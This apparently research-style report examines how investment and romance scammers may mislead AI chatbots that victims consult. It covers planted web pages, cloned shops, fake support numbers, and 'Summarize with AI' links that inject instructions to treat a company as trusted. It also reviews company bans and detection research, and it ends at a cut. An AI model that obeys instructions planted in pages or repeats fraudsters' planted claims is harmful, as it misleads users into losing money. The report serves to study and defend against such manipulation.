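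Two women who have spoken publicly about Love were not persuaded by an AI answer. One, who gave her name as Cara, looked him up early on and found he was not on the 49ers roster, according to TMZ's *Woman Says Fake 49ers Player Daejon Love's Story Fell Apart Fast* (2026). He replied with a five-minute voice message about football contracts. He claimed he was still with the team but could not be listed on the roster because a thumb injury had kept him from passing the medical part of his deal. She kept talking to him out of curiosity but refused to send the $1,000 he asked for. The other, Rachel Anderson, went on a date with him in 2024. He told her he was a Swiss property developer called John Prince, according to KTVU's *Woman went on date with man posing as 49er in romance fraud*. A search for that name would not have led her to his football videos.

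Some of the more than 60 possible victims may well have seen an AI answer and believed it. The FBI says three videos from Love's iCloud account were shared about 185 times, including with alleged victims, and that Love discussed his supposed career in at least one. It is unclear whether any of the three showed the AI Overview. The trial may settle this if prosecutors call women who describe what they checked before they paid.

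Even if a victim relied on the answer, it was about Love's job, not the investment. A job as a professional athlete would explain where his money came from and suggest that he didn't need the victim's, but it would not show that his "expedited account", which allegedly promised large and rapid returns, existed. A woman who described that offer in full to a chatbot would probably have received a warning, as investors did in Powdthavee's experiment.

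### Invented products, copied shops and false phone numbers

The other evidence that planted or fraudulent pages can reach chatbots' answers comes from outside investment fraud. China's annual consumer-rights broadcast on March 15, 2026 covered the abuse of GEO and featured an invented product that was promoted to chatbots. An invented product has no real customers or honest reviews, and neither does an investment platform that a scammer made up last week. If a chatbot recommends either one, the recommendation can only come from the promotional material or from the model's own fabrication.

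A well-known shop is harder to displace because it already has many genuine pages, but its reputation makes it worth copying. Ask Silver, a British service that checks suspected scams for the public, has drawn attention to cloned shops, which copy a real retailer's name and design. A chatbot can describe the brand accurately, using honest reviews of the real shop, and still do harm if it links to the copy. Fake trading platforms often use a real company's name too, so this method would work for investment fraud with little change.

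A chatbot can give a wrong address even when no one has planted a page for it to read. In 2025 the security company Netcraft asked models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family where to log in to 50 brands, using plain questions like those of a customer who had lost a bookmark. About two thirds of the web domains in the answers belonged to the right brand, 29 percent were unregistered, parked or inactive, and 5 percent belonged to unrelated businesses. The models had apparently guessed many of the wrong addresses. A fraudster could register an address that a model often gives, without having to influence the model's answers. Netcraft also found Perplexity directing a user to a fake Wells Fargo login page, which is closer to the Love case because the false page already existed.

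The security company Aurascape traced false customer-service numbers to text that scammers had planted for chatbots to find. The text was on YouTube, the review site Yelp, and government and university websites that the scammers had hacked. When Aurascape's researchers asked Perplexity for the reservations number of the airline Emirates, it gave them the number of a scam call centre. Scammers had supplied this number, whereas Meta AI apparently made up the answer it gave Dave Gaudreau. Anyone who asked Perplexity this ordinary question and then called the number would have met the definition's first three conditions.

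These tests show that false pages can reach chatbots' answers, and that a fraudster can sometimes put them there on purpose. None of the tests involved a victim deciding whether to invest, so we can only infer how well the method would work for an investment platform. It could work better, because a new platform has no genuine owner whose pages compete with the fraudster's. However, a promised return of 15 percent a month is more likely to trigger a chatbot's warning than a request for a phone number is.

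### Official registers

Some registers are much harder for a fraudster to falsify than a social media profile. Cohen reports that Chan did not appear in BrokerCheck, the public register of FINRA, which oversees American brokers, or in the SEC's database of investment advisers. Anyone who checked either one would have had good reason to doubt that he was a professional adviser. Barrasso suggests that people should treat AI search as a starting point and then check these registers, and that AI companies should treat the registers as authoritative.

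A name's absence from a list that should include it can outweigh many sources that support the claim. Suppose three profiles have misled a woman into being 59 percent confident that a man plays for the 49ers. If the roster on a given day omits only 2 percent of real players but every impostor, then failing to find his name should divide the odds that he is a player by 50. Her confidence falls to about 3 percent.

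Love's voice message to Cara challenged the 2 percent figure. If she had accepted that players with his kind of injury stay off the roster, his absence would have been just as likely whether he was a player or an impostor, and checking the roster would have been useless. A fraudster who expects the check can give the excuse beforehand, as Aliyah's caller did with the bank's warning. It then helps to check the excuse with someone the fraudster doesn't control. The team could have said whether an unlisted receiver was under contract, and it did when the FBI asked.

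Finding a name on a list has different limits. Prosecutors say that one of the names Love used was Jordan Love. A Green Bay Packers quarterback has the same name, so a search could have returned true pages about a different man. Fraudsters also register sham firms with false filings, as in the cases described by FinCEN and the SEC. Many of the people a victim might want to check, such as a property developer or a private investor who only gives tips to a girlfriend, do not appear in any register even if they are honest.

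If a user asks about an adviser, a chatbot could itself search the registers as well as the open web and report a missing entry prominently. It would have to handle spelling variants and common names carefully, because an honest adviser could lose clients if it wrongly said they were unregistered. It would also need to know which country's register applies, and a fraudster can claim to work in a country where checking is difficult.

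### Counting independent sources

For people and platforms outside the registers, a chatbot has to judge the pages themselves. It can best do this by asking whether each page would probably exist if the claim were false. A profile that Love controlled would exist either way, so it is weak evidence. An old match report by a journalist with no connection to him would be much stronger evidence, because an impostor could not easily have produced it.

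The simplest improvement is for the chatbot to keep track of who made each claim. It could answer, "His own social media accounts describe him as a 49ers player, but the team's roster does not list him," which is about as short as the false answer and gives the reader the two facts she needs. To do this, the system has to record who wrote each passage when it copies text into the model's input, and the model has to avoid changing "he says he is" to "he is".

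Shared authorship is often hard to detect, though. A fraudster can pay for articles on several sites, write reviews under many names or buy thousands of followers, and all of these seem to come from different people. Trusting certain kinds of site helps only until scammers break into one, as they did with the government and university pages that Aurascape found. Checking the age of pages can help expose a platform that claims ten years of history but has left no trace before last spring. It would have helped less against Love, who had been building his persona for years.

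Stricter standards also hurt honest people. A new financial adviser with a small practice may have a website, a LinkedIn profile and little else, all of it written by her. A chatbot that required independent confirmation would reply that it could not verify her, just as it would for many impostors. That answer would be accurate, but people might ignore it if they saw it often, as Powdthavee worries they will with frequent warnings. The chatbot could reserve stronger language for cases where independent evidence should exist. For example, a lack of press coverage is far stranger for a professional footballer than for a financial adviser.

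Baller Alert quotes Douglas Olson, who leads the FBI's Portland office, advising people who meet someone online to "verify with other real people and individuals, not just on the internet". A friend who follows football might have dismissed Love's videos at a glance. But the women on the video calls also spoke to another real person, Chan, who allegedly confirmed everything. Olson's advice works only if the victim finds the other person herself, through someone unconnected to the man she is checking.

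## What AI companies and regulators have done

AI companies have published a good deal about scammers who use their products, but much less about victims who use them. Most of their fraud reports describe accounts they have banned.

### Banning scammers' accounts

OpenAI's *Romance-baiting scam* (2025) describes a group, apparently based in Cambodia, that used ChatGPT mostly to translate conversations between Chinese and Japanese or English. The operators replied to public posts by men who seemed to be over 40, many of them in medical professions, and often talked about golf. Within days they tried to move the conversation to a more private app. Sometimes they asked the model to reply as a flirtatious young woman and gave it her biography, which typically mentioned that she dabbled in online investment. Some of the chats ended with the target calling the approach a scam, while others mentioned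 transfers of thousands of dollars. OpenAI banned the accounts and shared information about them with other companies and the authorities.

OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) covers further networks, probably in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. One sent text messages inviting Americans to WhatsApp groups, where about half a dozen accounts discussed investments. One account played the expert, and the others played investors with varying degrees of confidence. The scammers had prepared the whole conversation and translated it from Chinese in a single block, so the seemingly independent opinions a newcomer would have seen all came from the same people.

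OpenAI reported banning a Cambodian scam network in July 2026, which it had found through a lead from WhatsApp. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), the network's members combined romance, investment and gambling scams and also posed as police. They used ChatGPT to make forged passports, stock-purchase confirmations and a fake cryptocurrency trading screen, and they told targets to keep the conversations secret. The scammers' messages suggest they dealt with hundreds of people, but OpenAI could not establish how much those people lost.

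Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a larger case. A studio in China ran more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human, although about three in four profiles were AI personas. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 personas running on Claude talked to at least 25,000 people, who paid to keep matching and messaging. The studio also hired real people for the video calls and social media follows that a suspicious user might ask for. It staged confirmation much as Daejon Love allegedly did, though not for an investment fraud. Anthropic banned the accounts and shared its findings with other AI companies whose models the studio had used.

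In June 2026 Google also sued the "Outsider Enterprise", an alleged phishing business based in China that sold criminals the tools to build fake websites and send texts linking to them. Swift (2026), in *Google brings first US suit over abuse of its AI products*, reports that a campaign could cost as little as $88 a week. Google says the network used AI tools including Gemini, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google sues suspected AI scam network* (2026). Apart from the lawsuit, Google disables the accounts and projects of people it catches misusing its models.

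Meta's numbers are much larger because scammers meet many of their victims on its platforms. Meta's *Fighting Scammers and Protecting People With New Technology and Partnerships* (2026) reports that in 2025 the company took down 10.9 million Facebook and Instagram accounts associated with scam centres and more than 159 million scam ads. These totals do not show whether fewer people lost money. OpenAI acknowledges that scam centres usually try to start again after a ban, so one operation can add to the count many times.

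### Why a ban leaves the victim's conversation untouched

A scammer who loses his ChatGPT account can no longer use it to translate and write messages. But he can still tell a victim over WhatsApp what to ask from her own account, and her questions don't break any rules. A scammer can do this without ever having used an AI product himself.

Bans can help a victim indirectly if the AI company shares what it knows with a messaging service, which may then cut off the scammer's contact with her. But scammers can explain away the cutoff. After WhatsApp closed the fake investment groups, OpenAI found the operators generating messages that blamed a competitor for falsely reporting them. A victim who believed this might repeat it to a chatbot as fact.

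AI companies sometimes receive messages written by a scammer's targets, as OpenAI did when scammers pasted them into ChatGPT. OpenAI's case studies describe passing information to industry partners and authorities, but they do not mention any attempt to warn the targets. A pasted message may not identify the person who wrote it. WhatsApp could warn targets more easily, since it knows which accounts a banned scammer has contacted.

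The dating-app case suggests that a company might notice little in a victim's conversation. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play app, and Anthropic found that the deception was not visible in any single exchange. Investigators could connect thousands of personas and shared infrastructure, but a coached victim has one account and perhaps one short conversation, which gives a company no such pattern to find.

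An account ban could directly stop a promoter from asking a chatbot about his scheme 50 times and posting the only favourable answer, because he has to use his own account to do it. Without other evidence, though, his questions would look like those of a nervous investor.

### Removing sites from search results

Companies can also act on the pages that a chatbot reads. When the Guardian asked OpenAI in June 2026 about cloned shops in ChatGPT's answers, OpenAI replied that it had removed the sites from its search index and that users could report others through a form, according to TechSpot. Retail Gazette's *Scam warning as fake retailer websites appearing in ChatGPT search results* describes similar efforts by the retailers Dunelm and Next. Dunelm works to have fraudulent copies removed whenever it learns of one, and Next was doing the same for its Russell & Bromley brand.

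Removing a site from the index is one of the few company measures that would work even when a scammer has coached the victim on what to ask, because the chatbot's search should no longer return the site however she words her question. But companies remove sites one at a time, usually after someone has noticed the fraud. A scammer can put the same shop at a new address, and the removal does not affect other companies' chatbots unless those companies learn of it and act too.

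An invented investment platform is likely to stay online longer than a copy of a real shop such as Dunelm, which has customers who complain and staff who look for copies. The invented platform has no genuine owner to object, and its victims, who are best placed to report it, believe in it until a withdrawal fails. Removing fake websites would also have done little about Love, whose false claims were on ordinary social media accounts.

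Regulators take down sites as well. Australia's financial regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission, says in *An AI investment scam journey* that it removed more than 19,400 online scams in the year to June 2026, 182 percent more than the year before. The increase could reflect more fraud, faster enforcement or both. Google, in *How we're combatting AI scams with security, legislation and more*, attributes 9,000 fake websites and over a million fraudulent web addresses to the Outsider Enterprise alone.

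### Checking the scammer's own messages

Some newer tools examine the messages or calls between scammer and victim, so they don't depend on the victim's description. When a Messenger chat with a new contact resembles a common scam, Meta warns the user and offers an AI review of the recent messages. If the review finds a likely scam, Messenger suggests blocking or reporting the account. Google offers scam detection on Android that alerts people to suspicious conversations during phone calls, which could help a customer whose scammer is coaching her by phone.

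The Messenger review avoids the main weakness of asking a chatbot, because the model reads the scammer's own messages instead of the victim's summary, which may omit details. The review still needs the victim's consent, and a scammer could tell her to refuse. It may also come too early to catch romance baiting. Early messages are friendly and contain little to detect, as Gressel and colleagues found with commercial filters. By the time money comes up, the scammer has usually moved the conversation to another app and is no longer a new contact. The tool may work much better for fake job offers, the example Meta gives.

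### Published rules for chatbots' answers

OpenAI and Anthropic have published documents on how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) mentions the risk of the assistant "being misled by a third party", such as a website with hidden malicious instructions that the assistant might follow by mistake. To prevent this, the assistant should follow a chain of command, an order of authority that determines which instructions prevail.

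The chain of command does not address coached framing, because a coached victim is the real user and her question has a user's full authority even if a scammer wrote every word of it. It also would not necessarily have stopped Love's posts from misleading an AI that read them. The posts contained false statements about his career, and a model can reject every instruction on a web page but still treat its claims as true.

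The Model Spec's guidance on false or unsupported premises is more relevant. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe an August 2026 revision that clarified it. The guidance should help a victim who asks how long a withdrawal takes once she has paid the release tax, because the model can question the tax without knowing who suggested the question. The guidance would help less if every statement in her question were true but the decisive facts were missing.

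Under an October 2025 revision, models should acknowledge the feelings of people in distress or with ungrounded beliefs without reinforcing inaccurate or harmful ideas. The revision mainly addressed mental health, including delusions and mania, whereas most fraud victims have drawn reasonable conclusions from false evidence. Still, the same approach would suit a woman who asks whether her online boyfriend's platform is safe, since the model could take her affection seriously without accepting his claims.

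The revision also added a section called "Respect real-world ties", which discourages responses that could isolate people or make them emotionally dependent on the assistant. Its examples include relationship advice and loneliness. A model that applied this section broadly would be cautious about telling a victim she was right to hide the boyfriend's advice from her daughter. But OpenAI's summary presents the section as guidance for people who may treat the assistant as a companion, and does not mention a human partner who is isolating them.

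Anthropic's equivalent for Claude is a constitution released in January 2026. According to Lawfare, it sets out high-level values that override other instructions, but doesn't dictate exactly what the model should do in each situation. The lack of a specific rule on fraud victims would therefore be less informative about Claude than about a model that relied on detailed rules. A general commitment to users' interests could cover a fraud victim, but Claude would still have to recognise that she needs protecting.

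A limited search found no rule from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google for cases where a third party has steered the user. It also found no public document setting out how Gemini should respond in such cases. The companies may have internal guidance or training examples that cover them.

Published rules also describe how a company wants its models to behave, and the models may not always follow them. OpenAI calls the Model Spec a target and does not claim its models already follow it perfectly. Product changes can affect how a model gives warnings. According to OpenAI, a January 2026 change to the system prompt made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational by default, and an update in March reduced unnecessary caveats in GPT-5.3 Instant. These changes did not necessarily weaken warnings about fraud, but Powdthavee's result with an encouraging system prompt is a good reason to test whether they did.

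OpenAI has promised never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. The promise does not bind another company that builds a cheerful investment assistant on an OpenAI model. It also does not cover a well-meant instruction to be encouraging, because any loss of objectivity would be accidental.

### How often people ask ChatGPT about scams

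OpenAI's most widely repeated evidence that it helps potential victims consists of two estimates by Jack Stubbs, one of its investigators. *Scam-Spotting and Stopping*, an OpenAI newsletter from September 2025, gives a figure of around 15 million "scam check" messages a month worldwide. It also gives a ratio of three people using ChatGPT to protect themselves from scams for every attempt by a scammer to misuse it. The newsletter includes no method for either estimate.

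The ratio also differs between documents. The newsletter compares people with attempts, while OpenAI's account of an event with Stubbs compares interactions with attempts. The October 2025 case study gives the ratio as "up to three times", so if both sides were counted in messages, 15 million scam checks would imply at least five million messages a month from scammers. OpenAI has not published that figure.

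OpenAI can count only the scammer activity that it recognises, and a request to translate a friendly message looks innocent. If it missed half of scammers' use, a measured ratio of three scam checks to each use by a scammer would really be 1.5 to one. Its count of scam checks probably also leaves out many of the questions that a scammer would want a victim to ask. "Does this look like a scam?" is easy to classify, but a question about the tax on cryptocurrency gains is not, even if the person asking is about to pay a fake platform.

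Even an exact count would show only how many people ask for help, not how good the help is. OpenAI says it saw its model help people correctly identify the scam in every operation covered by its October report. That is encouraging, particularly because the operations included fake investment firms, but the company does not report how many people asked about the same scams and got a wrong or unclear answer.

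The newsletter's survey of 1,034 American adults found that 36 percent had used AI to help spot a scam. Only 16 percent of older adults had done so, although 64 percent of them said they would be likely to use a free, simple tool. OpenAI has since worked with AARP, an American organisation for older people, to teach them to use AI for this purpose. *Partnering with AARP to help keep older adults safe online* (2025) announced a training video as the first step. The newsletter's advice is to paste in the suspicious message, upload a screenshot or describe the call, then ask whether it looks like a scam. Asking this helps a victim whom a scammer has coached, because it raises the possibility of fraud, but she could still omit whatever the caller told her to leave out.

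### What regulators tell investors

American regulators advise people not to rely solely on AI-generated information when they invest. The advice appears in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Investment Fraud*, a joint alert from FINRA, the SEC's investor education office and NASAA, an association of state and provincial securities regulators. Most of the alert is about fraudsters who use AI or claim to. A shorter part explains that an AI answer may be invented or based on false information spread to manipulate a share price. The alert also warns that conversations with chatbots can lead to emotional or impulsive decisions.

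The regulators recommend confirming the underlying sources, looking at more than one, and asking a registered investment professional. Asking a professional is probably the most useful step for a coached victim, because an adviser can ask who proposed the investment and notice an evasive reply. Looking at several sources helps only if they are independent, and Love's profiles were not.

ASIC warns Australians more directly about planted pages. It says scammers know that people research investments, so they create false information designed to appear in search results, reviews and AI-generated answers. It advises investors to look up the person or company in its professional registers, read what the licence allows, and check a list of suspicious businesses and websites. The list has more than 4,000 entries, and ASIC updates it daily. Finding a platform on the list is a strong reason not to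 invest, but a new platform may be missing because nobody has reported it yet.

A limited search found no guidance from Britain's FCA on how to check a particular offer with a chatbot.

Neither the American alert nor ASIC's page tells investors to be suspicious if the person selling an investment suggests what to ask an AI. Banks already warn customers to be suspicious of anyone who tells them what to say to bank staff. A regulator could add a similar sentence about chatbots without waiting for a confirmed case, and the advice would do very little harm to honest advisers. Some people would see it before a scammer contacted them, although a victim who already trusted the scammer might ignore it.

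### Who is answerable for a false reassurance

The American alert states that it has no legal force and creates no new obligations. It refers to existing laws that generally require securities firms, professionals and trading platforms to register. Those laws are aimed at whoever sells or advises on the investment. The alert does not discuss whether a chatbot that approves a fraudulent scheme could break these laws.

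A limited search found no law in force that specifically makes a chatbot provider liable for falsely reassuring someone about an investment. General law on negligence or consumer protection might still apply. In Britain, the FCA's survey report treats AI-generated financial information as unregulated.

The nearest decision is a Canadian ruling against an airline. Air Canada argued that the chatbot on its website was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal called this a "remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its site, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot. Consumer NZ's *Google's AI told me a scam email was legit* recounts the ruling and describes how an AI Overview vouched for a scam email to the writer's partner. When Consumer NZ raised the incident with Google, a spokesperson replied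 that the vast majority of AI Overviews are helpful and factual.

The ruling's reasoning would fit Dave Gaudreau's case fairly well, because Meta's own assistant, inside Meta's app, gave him false information about how to contact Meta. Someone who asks ChatGPT about a trading platform is in a different position, because OpenAI neither runs the platform nor claims to know its business. The tribunal handles small claims in one Canadian province, and its decisions do not bind other courts.

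A claim would be harder still if the scammer had told the victim what to ask. She might have to show that the answer was wrong or careless, that she relied on it, and that she would otherwise have kept her money. If she asked only whether investors owe tax on cryptocurrency gains, the chatbot's "yes" could be correct. The provider could also argue that she hadn't mentioned the platform's demand for money. Her best argument might be that the provider knew about such frauds and could have added a short warning.

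Proposals and voluntary agreements mostly address problems other than chatbots vouching for scams. In March 2026, Meta signed a voluntary industry accord against online scams, whose participants also include OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and the dating company Match Group. Google supports seven bills in the US Congress, including the Stop SCAMS Act, which its sponsors say would create a national strategy to coordinate law enforcement, government and industry. That could help close scam compounds and fake sites, but as the sponsors describe it, the bill would not determine who pays when a chatbot reassures a victim.

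## Whether coached questions can be recognised

An AI company could write a rule for questions that a scammer has shaped, but a model could follow it only if it could identify those questions. For example, a woman might ask whether crypto platforms normally hold a withdrawal until the customer has paid tax. A model might notice that the demand for tax suggests fraud, that she hasn't named the platform or explained how she found it, or signs that someone else suggested the question. Any of these can be true without the others. An honest fund manager may suggest questions to a client, and an uncoached victim may leave out the most important fact.

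### Fraud, missing facts and coaching

To detect fraud, a model compares the user's description with known schemes. Models did this well in Powdthavee's experiment, where the descriptions contained the warning signs. To detect missing facts, a model has to identify the facts its answer depends on and check whether the user has supplied them.

Coaching is harder to detect because it concerns how the question came to be written. The wording is evidence of coaching only if a coached person is more likely to type it than anyone else is. As in the earlier calculations with Bayes' rule, what matters is a ratio:

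P(question if coached) / P(question if not coached).

Scammers can keep this ratio near 1 by suggesting a range of questions that ordinary investors also ask. If they all suggested the same question, its ratio would rise, but most people asking it might still be ordinary investors.

Coached victims may also show few signs of lying, because many believe what they type. *Do False Memories Look Real?* describes an experiment in which observers watched videos of people recalling emotional events, some of which had never happened. The observers correctly identified 60 percent of the false memories and 53 percent of the true ones, compared with 50 percent expected from guessing. A victim who sincerely believes in a fake platform resembles someone who remembers a false event, although a chatbot usually has only text to judge.

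Banks can check for warning signs that are normally unavailable to a chatbot. Tellers look for customers who seem nervous, secretive or rushed, or who stay on the phone during the transaction, according to ConsumerAffairs (2026). FedPayments Improvement's *Considerations for Financial Institutions to Detect Scams*, guidance from a Federal Reserve programme, adds signals from the account, such as a first payment to a crypto platform or money drawn from a retirement account.

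A model may not need to detect coaching. If it recognises the fraud, it can warn the victim whoever wrote the question. If it notices that she hasn't said who proposed the investment, it can ask, which is equally useful whether she left this out from embarrassment or because the scammer told her to. This approach is weakest when the scammer has filled the gaps with plausible lies. A victim who believes she found a licensed exchange by herself may answer every question sincerely and still describe what sounds like an honest investment. Knowing that she had been coached would then help, but the model would have no more evidence of coaching than of fraud.

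### How well models ask for missing facts

The best evidence comes from law, where people without legal training often don't know which facts matter. *LexPilot* (2026) tested models on consultations about Chinese civil cases with details missing. The researchers told each model to ask for clarification and gave it two rounds to do so. A question counted as useful if it was relevant to the central issue and the facts of the case could answer it. Claude Opus 5 did best, but it asked no useful questions in about 26 percent of consultations. A specialised legal model, LegalOne-8B, was fairly good at spotting omissions but worse than most general models at asking about them.

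Because the researchers required a question, the test did not cover another common failure, not asking at all. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) describes models that recognise an ambiguous question but rarely ask the user what it means. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites an experiment in which, 41.1 percent of the time, models silently assumed a value for the missing information and answered. Poor questioning can also be hard to notice when the answer is thorough. In *DLawBench* (2026), another test of legal consultation, GLM-5.1 mentioned 77 percent of the relevant facts in its final memo but scored only 0.36 out of 1 for asking follow-up questions and verifying what the client said.

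Investment fraud may be an easier case than law. A few questions can bring out much of the relevant information, such as who suggested the investment, who controls the account that receives the money, and whether the investor has managed to withdraw a large sum. A model could learn to ask them routinely. But *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites a study in which ten models asked too few questions, and the problem worsened as conversations grew longer. This could affect a victim who first mentions her investment after an hour of discussing something else.

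### Possible signs of coaching

The most obvious sign of a coached question is wording copied from someone else, such as a formal paragraph about "liquidity verification" from a user who normally writes short, casual messages. But people often copy text from emails, brochures and forums, and OpenAI advises users to paste in suspicious messages, so the copied wording may come from someone who is being careful. Identical wording across accounts is also ambiguous. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found large numbers of prompts with identical templates in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, apparently because people were running automated tasks such as translation.

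How a prompt reached a chatbot can sometimes show that someone other than the user wrote it. Microsoft (2026) found companies putting prompts behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking a button opened the user's own assistant with the company's text already entered, including an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. In 60 days of reviewing links in email traffic, Microsoft found 50 such prompts from 31 companies. One promoted a financial blog as the place to go for information on crypto. All came from real businesses rather than scammers, but they show that outsiders do write prompts for other people's chatbots. An assistant could record that a prompt arrived through a link, which would be much better evidence than the prompt's style. The link might still be innocent, for example if a teacher had shared an exercise with a class. A scammer could also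 avoid using a link by having the victim type the question.

A scammer might coach a victim to ask for a one-word verdict, but people who are reading on a small phone or find chatbots long-winded might ask for one too. The request is weak evidence of coaching unless the user keeps refusing a fuller answer, and even then the user may just be impatient.

A request for a statement to show someone else is a more specific sign of coaching. A scammer might want a paragraph confirming that the investment is sound, which the victim could give to her bank or her husband. But people who aren't being coached may ask for the same thing, since couples make financial decisions together and a club treasurer has to explain an investment to the members. The chatbot can tell from the request that another person has doubts or a say in the decision, but not who thought of asking a chatbot.

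A user's reluctance to name the payee usually shows only in reply to a question from the chatbot. Scammers have good reason to encourage this reluctance, since the name might belong to a stranger with no connection to the platform. But many people sensibly avoid giving financial details to a chatbot, and others may not know the payee's name yet because they are still deciding whether to invest.

If a user mentions an adviser she met online, that suggests fraud more than coaching, since a scammer who was coaching her would probably tell her to leave him out. Mentioning him freely may even be slight evidence that nobody has shaped her question. The adviser may also be legitimate, because many people now find honest advisers through online searches.

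Several signs together are stronger evidence of coaching than one, but they can share an innocent cause. Someone in a hurry on a phone, for example, is likely both to paste text and to ask for a short answer. A model that treated these two signs as independent would overestimate how strongly they suggest coaching.

### Research on detecting scams and manipulation

Detectors do well when they have access to the scammer's messages. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (Adnan, Manjunath and Khare, 2026) describes a system that keeps a running summary of a conversation and updates its assessment as messages arrive. The researchers tested it on 128 scam conversations, 110 of them real, and 150 harmless ones. It caught 98.4 percent of the scams and wrongly flagged 2.7 percent of the harmless ones. Most of the harmless conversations bore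 little resemblance to a scam, so the researchers also wrote 76 that began like scams but were harmless. On these, the false-alarm rate rose to 6.6 percent.

The system also flagged all 83 conversations in a collection of real romance frauds, half of them within six messages. The collection contained no honest conversations, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored the same. When the researchers gave the underlying model only the last six messages of each conversation, which left out much of the evidence, it caught 48 percent of the frauds. A victim who summarises months of messages in a single question may leave out even more. One of the two scams that the full system missed in the main test was a romance-baiting conversation that never reached a request for money.

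*The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios* (Ma, Yanai and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a chatbot's position by using the victim's account instead of the scammer's messages. Its system follows a call in which a bank employee asks a customer about a suspicious payment, and tries to identify the type of scam. It named the right broad category 84 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for GPT-5.4 when given five worked examples. For the 18 more specific types, accuracy was 56 to 58 percent when the customer first revealed something useful and rose by 11 to 16 points after one more exchange, which suggests that a single follow-up question can help a lot.

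The abstract describes the 1,115 conversations as real, but a security company generated them from real fraud investigations to protect customers' privacy. The task was also easier than a chatbot's because the bank had already flagged the payment and its employee kept asking about it. In Ma and colleagues' example, the customer readily explains that a supposed utility company insisted on gift cards. A coached customer might have said the cards were birthday presents.

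*PreScam* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2026) is less directly relevant to coached questions. It turned victims' reports into 11,573 structured scam conversations and tested how well models could judge when the scammer was about to request money or information. Four general-purpose models scored between 63 and 70 on AUC, a measure of how well they ranked the moments by risk. A simple formula based only on how many rounds of conversation had passed scored 77.6, and a small model trained for the task scored 83.4. The general-purpose models' knowledge of scams evidently did not make them good at following one as it developed, although newer models may do better.

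Like most scam detection, research on psychological manipulation is limited to text in which the manipulator is present. *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection* (2025) compares collections of 5,000 dialogues from web videos, 4,000 from film scripts and 1,038 from courtrooms. None consists of questions that a manipulated person later asked a chatbot. A limited search found no dataset of coached questions and no published detector for them.

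### Why most alarms could be false

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if coached questions are rare. Suppose scammers have coached 2 percent of 100,000 questions about investments. A detector that catches 90 percent of the 2,000 coached questions finds 1,800. If it also wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 98,000, it produces 4,900 false alarms. Only about 27 percent of its 6,700 flags are correct.

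| Share of questions coached (illustrative) | Correct flags | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 180 | 4,990 | 3.5% |
| 2% | 1,800 | 4,900 | 27% |
| 10% | 9,000 | 4,500 | 67% |

The detector's error rates are the same in every row. At those rates, most flags would be correct only if coached questions made up more than about 5 percent of all questions. Nobody knows the true share, and since no case has been confirmed, it could be far below 0.2 percent.

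Catching more of the coached questions would barely help. If 2 percent of questions were coached, a detector that caught all of them would still be right about only 29 percent of the questions it flagged. Reducing false alarms matters much more, because ordinary questions far outnumber coached ones. For half of its flags to be right, the original detector could wrongly flag no more than about 1.8 percent of ordinary questions. If only 0.2 percent of questions were coached, the limit would be 0.18 percent. The system that Adnan and colleagues built could read the scammer's messages, and it wrongly flagged 6.6 percent of the conversations that resembled scams.

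A larger share of flags would be correct if the detector looked for fraud rather than coaching. Suppose another 3 percent of questions come from victims whom nobody has coached. Flagging these questions would be correct for a fraud detector but a false alarm for a coaching detector. With the same error rates and 5 percent of questions as targets, the fraud detector would make 4,500 correct flags and 4,750 false alarms, so about 49 percent of its flags would be right. How much the false alarms matter depends on what the model does after a flag, since an extra question does an honest investor far less harm than an accusation.

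### A test with matched accounts

Researchers could measure the problem without finding coached victims. They would start with detailed accounts of real frauds and write several versions of each. One version would be complete, others would each leave out one decisive fact, such as the online boyfriend or the blocked withdrawal, and one would leave out all the decisive facts. Since the fraud would be the same in every version, any change in the chatbot's answer would come from the omission.

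The test would also need genuine products, some of which should be indistinguishable from the frauds once the decisive facts are removed. For example, two users might send the same message about putting a tenth of their savings into crypto, one planning to use an ordinary exchange and the other a fake platform. A model can't tell them apart from the message, so it can serve both well only by asking about the missing facts or by giving advice that clearly depends on them.

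If the model asked, a simulated user would reply from a fact sheet. Some would answer candidly, some wouldn't know, and some would give an excuse that the scammer had supplied. The researchers would run each conversation many times, because answers vary, and record three results:

1. False reassurance, meaning how often ordinary readers would take the answer as support for a fraud. People should judge at least a sample of the answers, because what matters is how a human reader would take them.
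2. Useful follow-up questions. *LexPilot*'s criteria of relevance and answerability would be a good start, but the answer should also be capable of changing the advice.
3. False alarms, meaning how often the model treated a genuine product as a probable fraud.

All three measures are needed because a model could do well on any one of them and still be useless. A model that condemned every investment would never give false reassurance, and one that asked a dozen questions each time would ask some useful ones. In *LHAW* (2026), which gives AI agents long tasks with incomplete instructions, GPT-5.2 asked for unnecessary clarification in 38 percent of the trials in which it asked anything, while the Gemini models were the most likely to ask too little. The investment test should therefore also record how many questions the user had to answer.

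Parts of this design already exist. *When and What to Ask* (2026) presents a benchmark that removes details from questions and gives the grader a checklist of what is missing. A second set of questions keeps the details but adds confident false claims. This format would suit a test case in which a victim asks how to pay a "release tax". *AgentAbstain* pairs tasks that an AI agent should carry out with similar tasks that it should not.

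A separate experiment could test whether coaching itself leaves traces in the questions people ask. Researchers might describe a fictional investment to volunteers and have half of them write their own question for a chatbot. The others would first talk to an actor playing the seller, who would suggest what to ask. If neither people nor models could tell the two sets of questions apart, that would be good evidence that the questions contain little that a coaching detector could use. But the volunteers would have no savings or romance at stake, so a detector that worked on their questions might still fail on those of real victims. *Victim as a Service* (2025) points out that researchers lack data covering scams from beginning to end, which makes it hard to evaluate defences realistically or to study how scammers adapt.

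### How fraudsters could adapt

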